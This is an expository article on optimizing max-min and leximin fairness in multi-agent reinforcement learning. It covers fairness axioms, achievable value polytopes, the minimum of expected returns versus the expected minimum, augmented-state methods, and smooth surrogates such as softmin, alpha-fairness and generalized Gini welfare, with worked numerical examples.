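# Optimizing Max-Min and Leximin Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

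## Worst-off-first objectives and the learning problem

Max-min fairness and leximin fairness are two objectives for decisions that affect several parties. Under max-min, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst-off party does best. If several options are equally good for the worst-off party, leximin picks the one that is best for the second worst off, then for the third, and so on. Both rules come from moral philosophy and welfare economics, where they rank social arrangements. Computer scientists have since applied them to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The natural applications are systems that ration something among many people, such as traffic lights that divide green time between lanes or controllers that divide network capacity between users.

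### Returns, agents and recipients

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem is modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At every step the learner observes the state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

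Adding recipients changes only the reward. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single number with a vector that has one entry for each person the system affects. If $r_i$ is the reward of recipient $i$, then a policy gives that recipient the expected return

$$v_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

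and the list $(v_1(\pi), \dots, v_n(\pi))$ is the policy's value vector. Single numbers always rank two policies. Value vectors often do not, since one policy may be better for recipient 1 and the other for recipient 2, and so the designer has to add a rule that ranks them.

The recipients in a fairness objective need not be the agents. Much of the multi-agent literature treats fairness as fairness among the learners, but *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois et al., 2021) distinguishes $N$ agents from $D$ users. In a traffic system, the agents are the junction controllers and the recipients are the drivers. The older formulation is the special case in which each agent has exactly one recipient, itself.

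The best achievable outcome for the worst-off recipient also depends on whether the agents decide jointly. A central policy observes the whole state and chooses all the agents' actions together. Agents who act separately each apply their own policy to their own observations, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose two agents each choose left or right. Recipient 1 gets a reward of 1 if both go left, and recipient 2 gets 1 if both go right. A central policy can toss one coin for both agents and give each recipient 0.5 on average. If each agent tosses its own coin, they go different ways half the time and each recipient gets 0.25 on average, which is the most that separate policies can secure for both.

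### What a fair ranking should satisfy

Welfare economists usually assess a ranking of value vectors against axioms, and the work on fair reinforcement learning leans on three of them.

One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto efficient if no available policy dominates it. Some people would not count Pareto efficiency as part of fairness, but Zimmer and colleagues reply that without it, giving nobody anything would be as good as giving everybody 100.

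*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines impartiality, or anonymity, as the requirement that a vector and any reordering of it are equally good, so (2, 9, 9) and (9, 2, 9) tie. The axiom is reasonable only if the recipients are alike in every respect that matters to the decision. The 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues explicitly assumes that they are.

The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle ranks the new vector above the old one when an amount moves from a better-off recipient to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. The transfer reduces inequality and leaves the total unchanged. For example, (4, 7, 9) ranks above (2, 9, 9).

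Pareto efficiency and the transfer principle each have a demanding and a lenient form. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes strong Pareto, which requires that a change count as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, from weak Pareto, which requires this only when everyone gains. It also uses a lenient transfer axiom, which requires only that an equalizing transfer not make things worse.

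### Max-min and leximin

The max-min objective is to choose the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_i \; v_i(\pi).$$

*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of leximin. Leximin compares two vectors by sorting each from its lowest entry to its highest. The better vector is the one with the larger entry at the first position where the sorted vectors differ. If the sorted vectors are identical, the two tie.

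Three policies with three recipients show how the objectives come apart.

| Policy | Value vector | Sum | Lowest entry | Second lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 9, 9) | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| B | (3, 3, 10) | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (3, 4, 5) | 12 | 3 | 4 |

A learner that maximizes the sum chooses A. Max-min rules out A and leaves B and C tied, each with a minimum of 3. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of C because its second-lowest value is 4, compared with 3 for B. This settles the choice before leximin reaches the 10 that recipient 3 would get under B.

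Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that max-min satisfies the weak axioms but not the strict ones. It ranks (3, 4, 5) equal to (3, 40, 50), and it ranks (3, 4, 10) equal to (3, 5, 9), which results from a transfer from the best-off agent to the middle one. Leximin prefers the second vector in each pair. A simpler fix is to add a tiny multiple of the average return to the minimum. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, do this and prove that the resulting policy is always Pareto efficient. This objective is still not equivalent to leximin, however. B and C have the same minimum, so it selects B, which has the higher average.

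People mostly object that leximin can impose large losses on others for a small gain to the worst off. Moving from A to C gives recipient 1 one more unit and takes nine in total from the other two. In Weng's more extreme example, leximin ranks (1, 1, ..., 1) above (0, 100, ..., 100), however many 100s the second vector contains. This is hard to avoid by adjusting the rule. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) considers conflicts between two people, with everyone else indifferent, where one of the two is worse off than the other under either option. If the worse-off person wins every such conflict, leximin is the only rule that also satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, and the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how people fare under those two. According to *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011),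 Amartya Sen, the economist who did most to formalize these rules, found the two-person principle appealing but its extension to one person against a billion much less so. Anyone who wants to keep the principle and reject the extension has to give up one of the other axioms.

The total return lost by choosing a fair policy depends on the problem. Zhang and Shah computed policies for a factory in which four work cells competed for twenty units of resources. The policy with the highest total return gave the cells 117, 184, 291 and 444. The fair policy gave every cell 251, which more than doubled the lowest return and lowered the total by about 3 per cent.

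Both objectives also assume that returns are comparable across recipients. If recipient 1's rewards are measured in units a third as large, the numbers triple and the three policies become (6, 9, 9), (9, 3, 10) and (9, 4, 5). The lowest entries are now 6, 3 and 4, so max-min and leximin both favour A. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) reject welfare functions of this kind for that reason. Rescaling a person's rewards does not change which policy is best for that person, so we cannot infer the correct scale from their behaviour. They turn instead to voting rules, which need only each person's ranking of the policies. Using the sum does not avoid the problem. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that it requires comparisons of gains between people, while leximin requires comparisons of levels (is this person worse off than that one?).

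### The set of achievable value vectors

With one central policy and finitely many states and actions, the set of value vectors a learner can reach has a simple shape, and most algorithms for max-min and leximin depend on it.

The key is to describe a policy by how often it visits each situation. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ assigns to every state-action pair its discounted visit frequency,

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

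(Alamdari and colleagues multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to 1.) Each recipient's expected return is then a weighted sum of visit frequencies, with that recipient's rewards as the weights:

$$v_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

Only some lists of frequencies are possible. They cannot be negative, and the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow from elsewhere:

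$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

where $\mu$ is the starting distribution and $P$ the transition rule. Conversely, any $d$ that meets these conditions belongs to some policy, which one recovers by dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. The conditions are finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and the frequencies are bounded, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope: a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, like a cut gem in many dimensions.

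Value vectors depend linearly on the frequencies. A linear map preserves averages, so it sends a polytope to a polytope, and the achievable value vectors therefore form a convex polytope as well. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove this for discounted problems and show that deterministic policies attain all the corners. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves it for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the set remains a convex polytope under the usual safety constraints, which only add linear inequalities.

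Convexity means a designer can always mix policies. If two policies have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), some randomized policy achieves (0.5, 0.5), which raises the lowest expected return from 0 to 0.5. Randomization never helps in an ordinary problem, since some deterministic policy is always optimal, but here it can be necessary. Mixing does not change the result for A, B and C, though. Recipient 1 gets at most 3 under any of them, so any weight on A lowers the minimum, and among mixtures of B and C the second-lowest entry is highest at C.

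This guarantee does not hold when agents act separately. In the left-right example, they can reach (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the midpoint, so their achievable set is not convex.

When the model is known, max-min over the polytope is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. Zhang and Shah maximize a number $z$ subject to $z \le v_i$ for every recipient and the conditions on $d$. But the program needs a constraint for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Large problems therefore call for learning, but the usual learning algorithms do not fit the objective.

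One obstacle is that these algorithms maximize a single reward. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of fairness objectives, every fair policy also maximizes some weighted sum of the recipients' returns. For instance, weights of 35, 6 and 1 give C a score of 134 against 133 for both A and B. But nobody knows such weights before solving the problem, and even the right weights may not be enough. In the case of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the midpoint maximizes the weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then every mixture scores the same. A standard learner may therefore settle on either extreme and leave one recipient with nothing.

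The other obstacle is that fair objectives break the Bellman principle, as Siddique and colleagues noted in 2020. Most reinforcement learning relies on this principle, which says that an optimal policy stays optimal from every state it leads to, so a learner can build it backwards from the end. Suppose the first step gives two recipients rewards of (4, 0) whatever the learner does, and in the second step the learner chooses between (0, 4) and (3, 3). Ignoring the slight discount, the totals over both steps are (4, 4) and (7, 3), so max-min favours (0, 4). If the learner considers only the second step, max-min favours (3, 3). The fair choice depends on what each recipient has already received, which the current state may not record.

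### Where the objectives come from

The philosophical source of worst-off-first objectives is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under its difference principle, social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The book also contains a lexical version that moves on to the second worst off in case of a tie. The difference principle concerns "primary social goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than utility, and Rawls distrusted comparisons of utility between people.

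The utility version is largely Sen's. Sen taught a course on social justice with Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow at Harvard in 1968, and in the following years turned the difference principle into a rule about welfare levels that social choice theorists could compare with the utilitarian sum. By Gilardone's account, the name "leximin" dates from a 1976 paper by Sen, who acknowledged only in 1979, in a footnote, that this rule differed from Rawls's own principle. Social choice theorists now also call max-min the egalitarian rule. In reinforcement learning the entries of the vector are returns, so the field uses Sen's version.

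Max-min reached computer science partly through networking, where engineers used it to share out capacity. An early example in reinforcement learning is a variant of Greenwald and Hall's *Correlated Q-Learning* (2003), in which several learners settle at each state on the equilibrium that is best for whichever of them does worst. Zhang and Shah brought max-min to multi-agent decision processes in 2014, but as a planning problem with a known model. In 2019, Weng called for optimizing welfare functions that encode fairness in reinforcement learning generally, and included a small traffic-light experiment. A learner that gave extra weight to the worst-off lanes spread waiting times far more evenly across eight lanes than a standard learner did, and the average wait rose by 1.5 per cent. Within two years, Siddique and colleagues had adapted three deep reinforcement learning algorithms to the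 same kind of objective, and Zimmer and colleagues had extended the approach to many agents acting on their own observations.

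## Minimum of expected returns or expected minimum

The max-min objective as defined so far averages each recipient's return over runs and then takes the lowest average. A designer could instead take the lowest return in each run and then average those minimums. People use the phrase "maximize the minimum" for both, but the two objectives can favour different policies.

Let $G_i$ be the return that recipient $i$ gets in a single run, so that $v_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_i]$. The minimum of expected returns is $\min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_i]$, and the expected minimum is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\min_i G_i]$. The expected minimum is never the higher of the two. In every run the lowest return is at most $G_i$, whichever recipient $i$ one picks, and this remains true after averaging over runs. Hence

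$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\min_i G_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_i].$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which gives the same ordering for every concave welfare function, including generalized Gini welfare (a weighted sum of the sorted returns, with the largest weight on the worst off) and Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the returns). The two sides are equal only when the same recipient does worst, or ties for worst, in every run. The gap therefore measures how much the identity of the worst-off recipient varies from run to run.

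Researchers on multi-objective reinforcement learning call the minimum of expected returns a "scalarized expected return" and the expected minimum an "expected scalarized return". In economics and fair division, the usual terms are "ex ante" and "ex post". Most max-min algorithms use the minimum of expected returns, including Zhang and Shah's linear program and the learning algorithms in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025). *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) optimizes expected welfare instead, mostly with Nash welfare. GGF-DQN, an algorithm from Siddique and colleagues (2020), mixes the two by optimizing an expected-welfare surrogate for an objective stated in expected returns.

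### One state and two actions

Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action 1 pays (1, 0), action 2 pays (0, 1), and there is no discounting.

| Steps | Policy | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Coin flip | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Coin flip at each step | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Alternate | 1 | 1 |

With one step, the expected minimum is 0 under every policy, because one recipient always gets nothing. With two steps, an independent coin flip at each step produces (1, 1) half the time, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) a quarter of the time each. Alternating always produces (1, 1). Each recipient averages 1 under both policies, but with coin flips the lowest return is 1 in only half the runs.

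Maximizing the minimum of expected returns can require randomization, as the previous section showed, but it does not require memory, because a memoryless policy can match the average visit frequencies of any policy with memory.

For the expected minimum, by contrast, randomizing never helps, but memory can be essential. A randomized policy amounts to drawing a deterministic policy before the run starts, so its expected minimum is the average of the expected minimums of the policies it draws from, which cannot exceed the best of them. Memory matters here because the state never changes, so a policy that sees only the state cannot alternate. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves more generally that, for objectives that depend on what happens in a single run, deterministic policies with memory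 suffice, and in some problems they do strictly better than every policy without memory.

The same paper shows how much optimizing the wrong objective can hurt performance. In a small test problem with three cost functions, the goal was to keep the highest of the three costs low within a single run, which is max-min with the signs reversed. A random policy scored 1.23, where lower is better. The best policy for expected costs scored 1.17, and a planner designed for the single-run objective scored 1.07. Optimizing expected costs thus improved on the random policy by a little over a third as much as the single-run planner did.

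The gap per step shrinks when random differences average out over many steps. Over 100 steps of independent coin flips, the minimum of expected returns is 50 and the expected minimum is about 46. Over 10,000 steps the figures are 5,000 and about 4,960, so the gap per step falls from 0.04 to 0.004. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) proves that in repeated allocation the gap grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \ln T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the gap per round approaches zero.

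But a long horizon doesn't always make the two objectives equal. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that for long-run averages they coincide if the system always settles into the same set of states, and generally differ if early chance events can trap it in different regions. They also generally differ under discounting, because the first steps get most of the weight and are too few for their randomness to average out.

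Repeated runs have the same effect as repeated steps, provided that the same recipients take part in all of them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) bounds the loss from optimizing the expected version when the outcome over $n$ runs matters. The bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The loss can be large when $n = 1$, as when someone trains a system in simulation and then uses it once. The expected minimum is the objective for a single run, and it approaches the minimum of expected returns as each recipient's returns are averaged over more runs.

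### Adding past rewards to the state

Neither objective has an ordinary Bellman equation over states, because the best way to continue from a state can depend on what each recipient has already received, as in the earlier example of a first step that gives rewards of (4, 0).

For the expected minimum there is a direct repair. Let the state include $R$, the vector of discounted rewards that the recipients have received so far in the run. With $T$ steps, the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$ with accumulated rewards $R$ satisfies

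$$V_t(s, R) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\, R + \gamma^t r(s,a))\big], \qquad V_T(s, R) = \min_i R_i.$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation on a larger state. The learner gets no reward until the end, when it gets the minimum of the totals. To give it earlier feedback, one can reward it at every step with the change in the minimum, $\min_i (R_i + \gamma^t r_i) - \min_i R_i$. These changes add up to the final minimum. When the policy alternates, the reward is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second.

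*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates the benefit of remembering past rewards. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the learner does. In the second step, the learner chooses between the same two rewards. A policy that knows the first reward can always choose the other one, so the lowest return is 4 in every run. A policy that sees only the current state repeats the first reward half the time, so its lowest return averages 2. Memory does not improve the minimum of expected returns here, because a coin flip in the second step already gives each recipient 4 on average.

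Tracking accumulated rewards does not let a learner optimize the minimum of expected returns one state at a time. Suppose chance sends the system to state X or state Y with equal probability. In X the learner chooses between rewards of (4, 0) and (1, 1) for two recipients, and in Y between (0, 4) and (1, 1). The best policy takes (4, 0) in X and (0, 4) in Y, which gives each recipient 2 on average. But a learner in X that applies max-min to future rewards takes (1, 1). Nobody has received anything at that point, so a record of past rewards does not change its choice. The best choice in X depends on what the policy would have done in Y. Algorithms for this objective therefore optimize the policy as a whole, for instance through the linear program over visit frequencies.

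Summing the minimum reward across agents at each step gives an ordinary Bellman equation without extra state. But this is a third, stricter objective, which scores alternation at 0 because at each step someone gets nothing.

The expected minimum is also harder to compute. Fan and colleagues turn the division of indivisible items into a decision process in which each state presents one item and the action decides who gets it. If two recipients value every item equally, the expected minimum can reach half the total value only if the items split into two piles of equal value. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Maximizing the minimum of expected returns is trivial in the same problem, because tossing a coin for each item gives both recipients half the total value in expectation. For Nash welfare, Fan and colleagues prove that even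 getting arbitrarily close to the best expected welfare is intractable in general. The linear program and its relatives solve the version with expected returns efficiently when the model is known.

Practical algorithms rely on approximation. Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning keeps a running total of each recipient's rewards and picks the action that maximizes the welfare of that total plus estimated future rewards. Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations from the current situation instead of computing a policy for every combination of state and history. This method needs a simulator, and its record of past visits becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight. That changes the objective, since someone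 who did badly long ago gradually loses their claim to compensation.

### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary reinforcement learning policy needs rewards only while it learns. Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy with accumulated rewards in its state needs to observe rewards for as long as it runs, because its state depends on them. They report that the literature had overlooked this.

In a video game or in online trading, rewards are still available after deployment. A robot that learns to fold clothes or handle liquids may be scored using motion capture, thermal cameras and accelerometers, which would normally stay in the laboratory when the robot is deployed. Rewards that a simulator computes from its internal variables are no longer available once the policy moves to a physical system. For a policy that is meant to be fair to people, keeping rewards available means that somebody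 must keep measuring how each person is doing.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state. The prediction can replace the reward if these inputs determine it, but not if the reward is partly random. In their example, the first step's reward is either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the model learns to predict the average, (2, 2). The policy has never encountered an accumulated reward of (2, 2), and no policy that receives only this prediction can choose correctly more than half the time, so the expected minimum falls from 4 to 2.

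They then add an alternative first action that leads to a guaranteed total of (3, 3). A learner should take this option only if it will not see the true rewards. They therefore recommend training on the reward model's predictions from the start if the true rewards will be missing later. Even so, losing the reward signal lowers the best achievable expected minimum from 4 to 3 in this example.

Agents that act separately have a further difficulty, because each would need to know what the recipients have received from the whole team. In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) let nearby agents exchange their running totals.

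### The dispute over which objective is fair

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that a fair learner must optimize the welfare of expected returns. Nonlinearity alone shows only that the two objectives differ, but there are better arguments for the same conclusion.

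One objection to the expected minimum is that it ignores who is worst off. Suppose one policy gives (2, 6) in every run and another gives (1, 9) or (9, 1) with equal probability. The expected minimum is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so it favours the first, which always leaves recipient 1 behind, even though recipient 1 would average 5 under the second. In the one-step problem, always choosing action 1 and flipping a fair coin both score 0. When there is only one item to give away, the expected minimum gives a lottery the same score as favouritism, yet societies treat lotteries as a form of equal treatment. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the example of randomized experiments, where participants have equal chances but receive different treatments.

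Maximizing expected welfare can also lead to a policy that lowers everyone's expected return. In a game that Chouaki and colleagues use, two agents can secure (5, 5) or randomize evenly between (11, 0) and (0, 11). The randomized policy gives each agent 5.5 on average, but its expected minimum is 0. Mandal and Gan define Pareto efficiency in terms of expected returns, and by that standard (5, 5) is inefficient. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) concede in an earlier paper, *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, that expected Nash welfare violates this axiom. They propose replacing the axiom with first-order stochastic dominance, under which one lottery beats another only if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold, and more likely to exceed some.

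The method in the 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues does not follow the paper's own argument. It adds accumulated rewards to the state and uses the change in welfare at each step as the reward. The paper proves that the total equals the expected welfare of the final returns, up to a constant, and then treats this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns. The two are equal in special cases, such as when every run turns out the same, but not in general. The method therefore trains on the objective that the paper rejects, although the paper computes its welfare scores by averaging the returns first. By Jensen's inequality, the training objective is still a lower bound on the intended one.

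Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. Their example compares a policy that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always gives each recipient slightly less than 0.5. The minimum of expected returns ranks the lottery higher, however small the difference. The 2025 paper by Chouaki and colleagues has a sharper case, shown here with numbers added. The recipients have so far received (0, 10). The learner can add (10, 0), which makes the totals (10, 10), or gamble on totals of (0, 20) or (20, 1) with equal probability. The gamble has expected returns of (10, 10.5). Max-min over expected returns ties the two options, and leximin over expected returns ranks the gamble higher because its second-lowest entry is 10.5 rather than 10. The gamble raises one recipient's expected return by 0.5, but in every run one recipient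 ends with 0 or 1. The expected minimum is 10 for the safe option and 0.5 for the gamble.

Chouaki and colleagues (2026) add a practical example in which several power plants supply a city's districts, and each district needs enough electricity every day. A district that had no power on Monday gains little from a double supply on Tuesday.

The paper's claim that expected welfare guarantees fairness at every execution is too strong, because the expected minimum is an average over runs. A policy that gives (10, 10) nine times in ten and (0, 0) otherwise has an expected minimum of 9, so it beats one that always gives (8, 8). *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) distinguishes such averages from an ex-post guarantee, which must hold for every possible outcome.

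Most of the disagreement is about whether a good run can make up for a bad one. If the same people go through many runs and their gains carry over, as with income or waiting time over a year of commuting, expected returns describe how well off they end up, and the minimum of expected returns is the natural choice. If the policy runs once, or if each run has to meet a need that cannot wait, the expected minimum fits better. Vamplew and Foale make much the same distinction. Economists have had a similar argument about taxation. *What is the general Welfare?* quotes a 1980 textbook by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, which reports that some writers take ex-ante welfare as the natural standard while others find it unacceptable.

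One policy can sometimes optimize both objectives. In the two-step problem, alternating is optimal for both, while the coin flip is optimal only for the minimum of expected returns. When several policies reach the same minimum of expected returns, choosing the one with the highest expected minimum does not lower the worst-off agent's expected return. Fair division has a more general version of this idea. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes "best-of-both-worlds" methods, which look for lotteries that are exactly fair in expectation and at least approximately fair in every outcome.

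## Smooth approximations of the minimum and generalized Gini welfare

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change to the policy's parameters that raises the objective fastest. This works well when the objective is a sum of rewards but badly when it is a minimum.

In the earlier problem with one state, action 1 gives rewards (1, 0) and action 2 gives (0, 1). A policy that chooses action 1 with probability $p$ has value vector $(p, 1-p)$, so the minimum rises with slope 1 until $p = 0.5$ and then falls with slope −1. A learner that starts at 0.45 and moves by 0.1 times the slope alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 forever. It gets closer to 0.5 only if the designer shrinks the step size. A smooth objective flattens out near its peak, so the steps shrink by themselves.

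With more recipients, another difficulty is that the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of $v_k$ alone wherever one recipient $k$ is strictly worst off. Under policy C, with value vector (3, 4, 5), following the gradient would trade any loss to recipient 2 for a tiny gain to recipient 1, until recipient 2's return fell below recipient 1's and the gradient switched to recipient 2. Once no change can raise the lowest return, raising the other returns does not improve the objective, so the learner can end up at B, with (3, 3, 10), instead of C.

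Designers often replace the minimum with a function that depends on every recipient's return but gives the most weight to the worst off. The common choices are the soft minimum, alpha-fairness and generalized Gini welfare.

### The soft minimum

The soft minimum of $n$ returns, with a sharpness parameter $c > 0$, is

$$\mathrm{softmin}_c(v) = -\frac{1}{c}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-c v_i}.$$

Its gradient is a weighted average of the recipients' gradients, with weights

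$$w_i = \frac{e^{-c v_i}}{\sum_j e^{-c v_j}}.$$

These weights are positive and add up to 1. For C they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $c = 1$. They approach equality as $c$ falls towards 0 and concentrate on the worst-off recipient as $c$ grows. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a smooth maximum and shows that the weights are the best choice for a decision-maker who gets a bonus for spreading probability around. An imagined opponent with such a bonus chooses the same weights in the game version of max-min learning.

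The approximation error has a simple bound. The sum has $n$ terms, and the largest is $e^{-c \min_i v_i}$, so the sum lies between that term and $n$ times that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$\min_i v_i - \frac{\log n}{c} \;\le\; \mathrm{softmin}_c(v) \;\le\; \min_i v_i.$$

The soft minimum is thus never more than $\log(n)/c$ below the true minimum, and it is that far below only when all the returns are equal. Roboticists use the same function to merge several safety constraints into one. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026) notes that a larger $c$ reduces the error but makes the function change more sharply where two arguments are nearly tied for the minimum.

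With the soft minimum, the slope of the tent at $p$ becomes $\tanh(c(1-2p)/2)$, which is 0 at the peak. Starting from 0.45 with the same step size, a learner with $c = 10$ moves to 0.496 and then to 0.500. With $c = 100$, the slope at 0.45 is almost 1, and the learner jumps back and forth as before. With $c = 1$, its first step only reaches 0.455.

The bound also guarantees that the soft minimum ranks two policies correctly when $c$ is above $\log(n)/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the gap between their lowest returns. For A and C, the gap is 1 and the threshold is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. For 1,000 recipients and a gap of 0.1, the threshold is 69. The right value of $c$ depends on the units, so a designer who switches from hours to minutes has to divide $c$ by 60. Adding a constant to everyone's return doesn't change the ranking, so the function can handle negative returns.

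### Alpha-fairness

Alpha-fairness comes from work on sharing network capacity, where Mo and Walrand proposed it in 2000. For a parameter $\alpha \ge 0$,

$$W_\alpha(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log v_i,$$

and the gradient gives recipient $i$ the weight $v_i^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 2$, someone with half as much as another gets four times the weight.

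The raw scores are hard to interpret, since they are negative for any $\alpha$ above 1. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, use an equivalent version that ranks policies in the same way,

$$\rho_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This is the return that would be as good as $v$ if every agent had it. It equals the plain average at $\alpha = 0$, tends to the geometric mean (Nash welfare) as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and tends to the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

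Multiplying every return by the same factor leaves the relative weights unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. This matters because a constant may have to be added to make the returns positive. The weight is infinite at a return of zero, and the formula is generally undefined for negative returns. Traffic controllers usually receive minus the waiting time as their reward, so they cannot use alpha-fairness directly. Fan and colleagues maximize the sum of $\ln(R_i + \lambda)$, with a small positive $\lambda$ in case some recipient has received nothing. A large constant, however, reduces the priority given to the worst-off. At $\alpha = 3$, C scores higher than A, but adding 10 units to every return reverses the ranking, because the relative difference between 12 and 19 is much smaller than that between 2 and 9.

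Unlike the alternatives, Nash welfare has the advantage that changing the units of one recipient's rewards doesn't change how it ranks policies, because the change multiplies every policy's product of returns by the same factor. Mandal and Gan prove that Nash welfare is essentially the only measure with this property that also satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and a continuity condition. They also show that the best policy for Nash welfare gives every recipient at least $1/n$ of what that recipient would get under the max-min policy. This guarantee is weak when there are many recipients, and Nash welfare chooses A over C.

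### Generalized Gini welfare

The economist John Weymark proposed generalized Gini welfare in 1981 as a way to build inequality into a measure of income. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum,

$$G_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0,$$

where $v_{(1)}$ is the lowest return. If the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, the function satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the strict transfer principle. An equivalent formula avoids sorting:

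$$G_w(v) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\sigma(i)}\, v_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ runs over all assignments of the $n$ weights to the $n$ recipients. The smallest sum comes from giving the largest weight to the lowest return, the second largest to the second lowest, and so on, which is the sorted sum. Each assignment defines a linear function of the returns, so $G_w$ is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave.

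Siddique and colleagues (2020) list the special cases of generalized Gini welfare. Equal weights give the average, and weights (1, 0, ..., 0) give max-min. A first weight near 1 and a small equal weight on everyone else give the regularized max-min objective that Zhang and Shah used. If the ratio between each weight and the next goes to infinity, the ranking becomes leximin.

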